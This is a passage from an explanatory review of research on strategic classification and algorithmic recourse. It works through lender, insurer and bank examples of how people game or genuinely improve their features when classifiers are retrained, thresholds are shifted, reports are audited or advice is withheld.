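The formula does not include the person's features, so everybody gets the same advice. People change a feature more if the classifier gives it more weight, if it is easier to change, or if it influences other features the classifier uses.

An example with one feature shows what retraining does. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true label equals the feature, and C is 1. Each round starts with new people from the original population. They all raise the feature by κw/2, and the institution refits w by least squares.

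| Weight w | Label changes with the feature | Label stays the same, κ = 2 | Label stays the same, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one retraining | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| After two | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| After three | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| After four | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| In the long run | 1.00 | 0.68 | keeps alternating |

If the change is real, retraining doesn't change the feature's weight. If people only game the feature, the institution lowers its weight. People then put in less effort, so the feature becomes informative again and the weight goes back up. These swings die down if κ is below 4. For larger values they continue, and advice based on this year's weights is out of date by next year. Gaming continues even when the model is stable, since at a weight of 0.68 everyone still raises the feature by 0.68 without any effect on the true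 label.

The swings depend on wᵀx having no constant term. Since everyone makes the same change, an institution that could adjust a constant would keep the weight at 1 and subtract whatever everyone had gained. Its predictions would be accurate again after one retraining, and people's efforts would have got them nothing. Real applicants differ in how much they respond, as the participants in Nairobi did, so a constant could not fully correct for their responses.

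Avasarala and colleagues prove that full retraining converges to a stable model if

κ < γ/(βΛ).

Here γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and β measures how fast its slope can change. Λ is large when actions are easy to take or when their effects spread widely through the causal graph. Under this condition the stable model is also close to the best possible one, and the distance between them grows with κ. A second method takes a small step towards the new optimum in each round instead of refitting completely, and converges under a similar condition.

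They ran both methods on an artificial loan dataset with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. With the constants estimated from these data, the theorem guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 10⁻⁸, at which people hardly change anything. In practice, full retraining converged within a few rounds on the Taiwanese data for every κ tested. On the loan data it converged for small values of κ but not for 5, 10 or 15. Small steps made steady progress on both datasets, though not every run reached the stopping point. Stable models also had a lower prediction error than a model that ignored people's responses, and this advantage grew with κ.

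In another experiment, Avasarala and colleagues made it impossible to change savings directly in the loan data. Savings still changed substantially because changes to other features affected them. In this model, savings depend directly on income.

According to the abstract, the approach yields models that "reduce incentives to game or manipulate non-causal features". But the paper does not measure gaming, for example by how much people's scores rose without a matching improvement in their true labels, and it includes no comparison with a model that leaves out the causal graph. Its baseline ignores people's responses, so the lower error could come simply from anticipating that people will respond.

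The data are also ill-suited to the question. Avasarala and colleagues estimated the effects of features on the label by regression, which can count a mere correlation as an effect. If the number of dummy credit card accounts had predicted repayment in the past, for example, opening more of them would appear to improve repayment. The labels may also be reversed. As printed, the formula for the loan data gives people a lower score for more income and savings, although higher scores are supposed to be better. The researchers describe the Taiwanese score as the predicted probability of the default label, so a high score would be bad unless they reversed the coding. These problems don't affect the convergence theorem, but how much causal modelling reduces gaming under repeated retraining remains unmeasured.

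## What if the classifier is chosen with the responses in mind?

An institution can retrain its classifier after people respond to it, or it can predict how they would respond to each possible classifier and choose the one that would then make the fewest mistakes. The problem of choosing a classifier this way is called *strategic classification*. Moritz Hardt and co-authors described it in 2016 as a game in which the institution first chooses a classifier, and people then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes.

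Fokkema and colleagues apply this idea to recourse. They write the population after recourse as Q_f because it depends on the classifier f. The institution looks for the f with the lowest risk on the corresponding Q_f.

### Moving the boundary

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants. The scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an applicant with a score of x has an x per cent chance of repaying. Without recourse, the best threshold is 50. The lender then accepts 500 people, of whom 125 default, and refuses 500, of whom 125 would have repaid.

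Now suppose that anyone who is up to 10 points short raises their score to the threshold, and nobody else tries. With a threshold of 50, everyone who started at 40 or above gets a loan. If the lender raises the threshold to 60, everyone who started at 50 or above gets one, the same people it would have accepted with a threshold of 50 and no recourse.

Fokkema and colleagues call a set of classifiers *invariant under recourse* if such a correction is always possible. For every classifier f in the set, there must be exactly one f′ in the set such that

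f′(φ(x₀)) = f(x₀) for all x₀,

where φ(x₀) stands for the features that a person who starts at x₀ has after responding to f′. Linear classifiers have this property if everyone within a distance D of the boundary moves to it and everyone else stays put. To cancel the effect of recourse, the institution replaces the rule xᵀθ + θ₀ ≥ 0 with

xᵀθ + θ₀ − D‖θ‖ ≥ 0,

which shifts the boundary by D into the accepted region.

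### Who gains from the shift?

Theorem 4 of Fokkema and colleagues covers the defiant case. If the set of classifiers F is invariant under recourse, the lowest possible error rate is the same with and without recourse:

min R_{Q_f}(f) = min R_P(f), with both minima over f in F.

Defiant people keep their original labels, so recourse can affect the error rate only through the decisions. By invariance, the institution can produce the same sets of decisions with recourse as without it, so the lowest error rate it can achieve is also the same.

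Theorem 5 covers the compliant case. If f is the best classifier without recourse and f′ is its corrected version, then

min R_{Q_f}(f) ≤ R_{Q_f′}(f′) = min R_P(f) − Δ.

Here Δ is the amount by which the error rate falls because people between the old and new boundaries have become more likely to deserve their acceptance. The lender's numbers are as follows.

| Threshold and response | Accepted without effort | Accepted after effort | Repay | Default | Refused, would repay | Mistakes |
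|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, no recourse | 500 | 0 | 375 | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| 50, all defy | 500 | 100 | 420 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| 50, all comply | 500 | 100 | 425 | 175 | 80 | 255 |
| 60, all defy | 400 | 100 | 375 | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| 60, all comply | 400 | 100 | 380 | 120 | 125 | 245 |

With a threshold of 60, compliance prevents five defaults, so Δ is 0.005. In this example, 60 is the best threshold under both responses. In other cases, the lender may be able to do better than f′ when the population complies, so the theorem gives only an upper limit.

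Everyone who gets a loan would also have got one without recourse. The 400 people above 60 are unaffected, and the 500 below 50 are refused either way. The lender would have accepted the 100 people between 50 and 60 as they were, but now they have to raise their scores first. If they defy, their effort just restores their own acceptance, and Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse then has only negative effects. If they comply, their effort lowers their risk of defaulting, and the lender has fewer defaults.

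At either threshold, compliance adds five people who would repay, since 100 people improve their chance of repaying by an average of 5 percentage points. With a threshold of 50, the people who improve had been refused and get loans as a result, while with a threshold of 60, the lender would have accepted them anyway. The lender makes ten fewer mistakes with a threshold of 60 and so prefers it, but rejected applicants would prefer 50.

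Fokkema and colleagues also show that Δ is positive for two overlapping Gaussian groups. Their printed formula assumes that everyone moves by the same amount instead of to the boundary, but the conclusion holds either way. In the earlier example with two such groups, if people can move half a unit, Δ is about 0.009 and the error rate falls from 12.4 to 11.5 per cent.

### When the shift is not exact

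Theorem 4 looks bad for applicants, but it is good for the institution, which avoids all the additional errors that defiance would cause. This depends on everyone being able to move the same distance, but in the Nairobi experiment some people found it twice as easy as others to change their behaviour.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants can raise their scores by 10 points without becoming more likely to repay, and the other half cannot raise them at all. The best threshold is then 55, and the lender makes 252.5 mistakes on average instead of 250. The 25 applicants who start between 45 and 50 and can raise their scores get loans, while the 25 who start between 50 and 55 and cannot raise theirs are refused, although they are more likely to repay. Defiance therefore leads to more mistakes even when the lender anticipates it, and some of the harm falls on applicants who did not change their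 scores.

The correction can also fail because the boundary cannot be moved. In the hospital example, a visitor either has visible symptoms or does not, so there is no stricter threshold to set. If everybody hides their symptoms when doing so helps them and nobody gets vaccinated, the hospital cannot reduce its error rate below the 9 per cent it had after retraining, compared with 5 per cent before the advice.

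### Leaving out features that people can game

The classifier loses those four percentage points by ignoring a useful but gameable feature. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) describes a car insurer with the same problem. Minivan drivers have fewer accidents, perhaps because many are parents who drive carefully, but someone who buys a minivan just to get a discount will not drive more safely. The insurer loses accuracy if it ignores minivans, and may also lose accuracy if it gives their drivers a discount.

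Their Lemma 1 separates these two losses for a rule that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. If people's actions are uncorrelated with their original features, the expected squared error is, up to a constant,

(error on the original population) + (error in predicting how people's actions change the outcome).

A reward for a predictive but gameable feature lowers the first term and raises the second.

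Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 and its best weight in the original data is 1, but changing it does not affect the outcome. Half of the customers respond to the rule by raising the feature by its weight w. If the insurer also adjusts the constant in its formula, the avoidable error is (1 − w)² + w⁴/4. This error is 1 if the insurer drops the feature and 0.25 if it keeps the full weight. The best weight is about 0.77, which reduces the error to 0.14.

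If customers responded ten times as strongly, the full weight would give an avoidable error of 25, so dropping the feature would be far better than leaving the rule unchanged. Reducing the weight to about 0.25 would be better still, with an error of 0.66. An insurer that cares only about accuracy should therefore usually reduce the weight of a gameable feature instead of removing it. However, some customers will then keep paying for minivans that prevent no accidents.

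### Rewarding real improvement

An institution that wants to design a classifier that gets people to improve has to know which changes would be improvements. Miller and colleagues prove this by considering a procedure that takes past data and the money and effort people's actions require, and either returns a classifier that incentivises improvement or determines that none exists. They show that any such procedure could also be used to work out the direction of the arrows in a causal graph.

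The software company in their example knows that open-source contributions and skill are linked, but not which influences the other. It runs the procedure with skill as the label and contributions as the only thing people can change. If the procedure returns a classifier, contributions must influence skill, and if it reports failure, the influence must run the other way. Running the procedure once for each link reveals the whole causal graph, provided that for every arrow in the graph, some change in the cause would raise the effect on average.

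Past data generally cannot determine these directions, so no procedure that relies on past data alone can reliably design such incentives. Miller and colleagues stress that this barrier is not computational. The institution needs another source of causal knowledge.

Shavit and colleagues propose getting it from the classifier, by trying out different rules and observing what happens. The institution first records the average outcome when it rewards nothing. It then rewards each visible feature on its own, either in turn or in parallel on different groups of people. In their model, people respond in proportion to the reward, so the measured gains over the baseline are, up to a common scale, the weights that will improve outcomes the most.

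Their insurer example shows why a trial can be more informative than knowing each feature's direct effect. Owning a car does not directly make anyone a safer driver, but people who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it, which improves the outcome by 2. A motorcycle licence directly improves the outcome by 1, but learning to ride makes people more reckless, which worsens it by 2. In a trial, rewarding car ownership would therefore improve the outcome by 2, and rewarding licences would worsen it by 1. The best rule for road safety rewards car ownership and penalises licences, although only the licence has a direct benefit.

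That rule would predict accidents badly, because it also rewards people who owned a car all along and are no safer for it. Shavit and colleagues conclude that when some causes are hidden, an institution may have to choose between accurate predictions and better outcomes. Their method also makes decisions less accurate while the trials are running. It suits cases where outcomes are known quickly.

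### Choosing what to accept

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear model in which a person is qualified if a weighted sum of their features reaches a cut-off. Each unit of change to a feature has a fixed cost, and changes to some features are pure gaming. People change whichever feature raises their score the most for its cost.

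If that feature brings real improvement, the institution can use the true cut-off. If the feature is gameable, the institution can raise the cut-off by the most anyone could gain by gaming it, and will then classify everyone correctly. This is the same correction as moving the lender's threshold from 50 to 60. But Ahmadi and colleagues point out that raising the cut-off may not be the best choice, because people who could have become qualified have no incentive to.

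They also consider an institution that picks from a list of criteria and accepts anyone who meets at least one of those it picks. Suppose a bank has three possible criteria and three unqualified applicants, who will each choose the cheapest criterion they can meet. The table gives the cost of meeting each criterion and whether doing so would make the applicant able to repay.

| Applicant | Show a balance of $30,000 | Take a money-management course | Pay off debts |
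|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, no | 2, yes | 3, yes |
| Ben | 1, no | 2, no | 3, yes |
| Carla | 1, no | 2, yes | cannot afford it |

Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm starts with the full list of criteria and removes any that somebody would game. At first, everyone would borrow money to show the balance, so the bank removes that criterion. Next, all three would take the course, but Ben would learn nothing from it, so the bank removes the course too. Ana and Ben then pay off their debts, and both become good borrowers.

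Removing a criterion in this way is never a mistake if the bank wants no bad loans. Ben chose the course from a longer list, so he would also choose it from any shorter list that included it. The algorithm therefore finds the largest number of good loans possible without any bad ones. But because the bank accepts no bad loans, Ana has to do more than she needed to, and Carla cannot get a loan although the course would have made her a good borrower.

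A bank might accept a few bad loans in return for many more good ones. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best list under this trade-off is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the numbers of applicants and criteria grow.

The bank can choose its list of criteria without knowing in advance what each action does. It only has to observe which criterion each applicant meets and whether they are then qualified. With ten criteria, it would need at most about 1,060 applicants to find, with 95 per cent probability, a list that leads to bad loans for no more than 5 per cent of applicants and comes within 5 percentage points of the best possible share of good loans. Naggita, a co-author, also discusses these models in the doctoral thesis mentioned earlier.

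A single threshold can also influence whether people game or improve. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that anticipates responses sets a higher threshold than one that does not. When improvement does not take too much effort, the lower threshold leads only some unqualified people to improve, while many manipulate their features. Qualified people who fall below the threshold may also manipulate their features, but this benefits the firm because it wants to accept them. In Theorem 4, by contrast, the higher threshold affects only who has to make an effort, not what kind.

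### Checking what people report

An institution can check some of the people it is about to accept instead of changing its classifier. In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues study a bank with a fixed classifier and a limited audit budget. A rejected applicant can make a real change or lie about having made one. An audit always uncovers a lie, and the liar then loses the loan and pays a fine.

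The loan is worth u to the applicant, the fine for lying is C, and the chance of an audit is q. Lying then has an expected cost of q(u + C), and a real change is the better choice if it costs less than that. With u = 1, C = 1 and a 10 per cent chance of an audit, people make a real change only if it costs less than 0.2. The bank can raise this limit to 0.6 by auditing 30 per cent of the people it would accept, or by increasing the fine to 5.

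Estornell and colleagues prove that the bank should be equally likely to audit every report that would lead to acceptance. If it checked some kinds of report less often, liars would choose those. The same policy is best for a bank that wants to maximise its profit and for one that wants as many people as possible to make real changes, because the bank profits from real changes but not from lies.

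The bank can also spend part of its audit budget subsidizing real changes, for example through free financial education. If every applicant values acceptance equally, the two kinds of bank would choose the same subsidy. Otherwise their interests can differ.

Applicants' average utility falls as audits become more frequent or fines increase. In experiments with simulated responses on four datasets, applicants paid the most in fines when the audit budget was moderate, because audits then caught many liars but did not yet deter them.

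An audit of this kind checks whether a reported feature is true, not whether it makes a person more likely to repay. The applicant who borrows $5,000 from a relative would pass because the $30,000 is really in the bank, and so would the programmer whose GitHub profile really contains hundreds of empty commits. Estornell and colleagues assume that real changes improve the true label, so their results apply to lying but not to other defiant responses. To deter those, an institution would have to check the label itself, as a hospital does when it tests a random sample of visitors for Covid.

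### Keeping the advice back

Advice also helps people who would rather copy an accepted profile than change, as in the simulations by Chen and colleagues. In their model, the institution has a fixed classifier, knows how hard each action is for people, and decides which rejected people to advise.

Suppose advice would give one applicant a 70 per cent chance of repaying. If a repaid loan again brings in 1 and a default costs 1, the lender can expect to earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from that loan. Suppose also that there is a 70 per cent chance that the applicant will post the advice in an online forum, where others with a 30 per cent chance of repaying could copy it. Each copier would cost the lender 0.4, so the expected loss per potential copier is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The advice is still worth giving if there is one potential copier, but not if there are two. If the advice takes people only to the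 decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is one half, the lender expects to earn nothing from the applicant's loan and would withhold the advice even if there were only one potential copier.

Chen and colleagues conclude that institutions will often withhold recourse from many people, or even everyone, unless a third party such as a regulator intervenes. They suggest a bank might advise only people whose features it can easily verify. Finding the best group to advise is NP-hard, but standard methods give good approximate answers.

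Withholding advice makes it harder for people to get accepted honestly, and in the simulations this burden differed by race, gender and age. Large subsidies for real changes reduced these gaps. Small subsidies sometimes widened the gap in who made real changes, because only people who already found those changes fairly easy could benefit.

### Populations that learn to fake or improve

The models so far have one institution and people who immediately choose their best response. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos instead let many institutions and users adapt gradually, and strategies spread when they earn more than average. Institutions are moderate or strict. Qualified users can apply as they are or pay 5 to raise their score further. Unqualified users can fake their features at a cost of 1 or improve at a cost of 5. A loan is worth 50 to a user,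 and an institution gains 10 if the user repays and loses 50 otherwise. In the main simulations, half of the users are qualified.

The outcome depends on whether moderate institutions can detect faking. In the baseline they cannot, so they accept people who fake. Strict institutions reject fakers, but also reject qualified users who have not raised their scores and unqualified users who have improved. Every starting point tested in the baseline led to all institutions being strict, all qualified users working to raise their scores, and all unqualified users faking without success. When moderate institutions could detect faking, 96 per cent of starting points led to moderate institutions and real improvement.

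With recourse, strict institutions also accept unqualified users who have improved. Most starting points then lead to a mixture of strict and moderate institutions, with every unqualified user improving and every qualified user making an effort to raise their score. Others lead to endless cycles. When nearly all institutions are moderate, faking spreads. This favours strict institutions, which leads users to improve again. Moderate institutions then recover because strict ones turn away qualified users. The cycles centre on 92 per cent moderate institutions and 20 per cent faking among unqualified users.

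The average payoffs below come from the paper's numbers. In the first row, included for comparison, nobody responds, so moderate institutions classify everyone correctly.

| Situation | Institution, per applicant | Qualified user | Unqualified user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Baseline | 5 | 45 | −1 |
| Moderate institutions detect faking | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Recourse, stable mixture | 10 | 45 | 45 |
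| Recourse, cycles | 4 | 46 | 45 |

Couto and colleagues consider the cycles more favourable than the stable mixture because fewer qualified users have to make unnecessary changes. But with these payoffs, qualified users gain only 1, while institutions earn 4 instead of 10.

The paper also finds that institutions can harm themselves by adapting too quickly. In a version of the baseline with 85 per cent qualified users and a gain of 20 from each good loan, some starting points lead to moderate institutions that accept everyone who fakes. The share of such starting points rises from 30 to 52 per cent when institutions adapt five times as fast as users.

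The baseline resembles Theorem 4 in that institutions become stricter, qualified people again have to expend effort to be accepted, and nobody improves. The stable mixture with recourse contradicts the pessimistic reading of that theorem, because unqualified users improve and get loans, and institutions earn twice as much as they would if nobody responded. The theorem still holds, since it covers only populations in which everyone defies regardless of the classifier. In the population model, as in the work on audits and criteria, people choose between faking and improving, and the institution can influence their choice.

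Qualified users are worse off in this mixture than if nobody responded, just as the applicants between 50 and 60 were. The improvement also depends on strict institutions detecting everyone who fakes. If faking got people past strict institutions too, unqualified users would earn 49 from faking and 45 from improving, so they would all fake whether or not institutions offered recourse.
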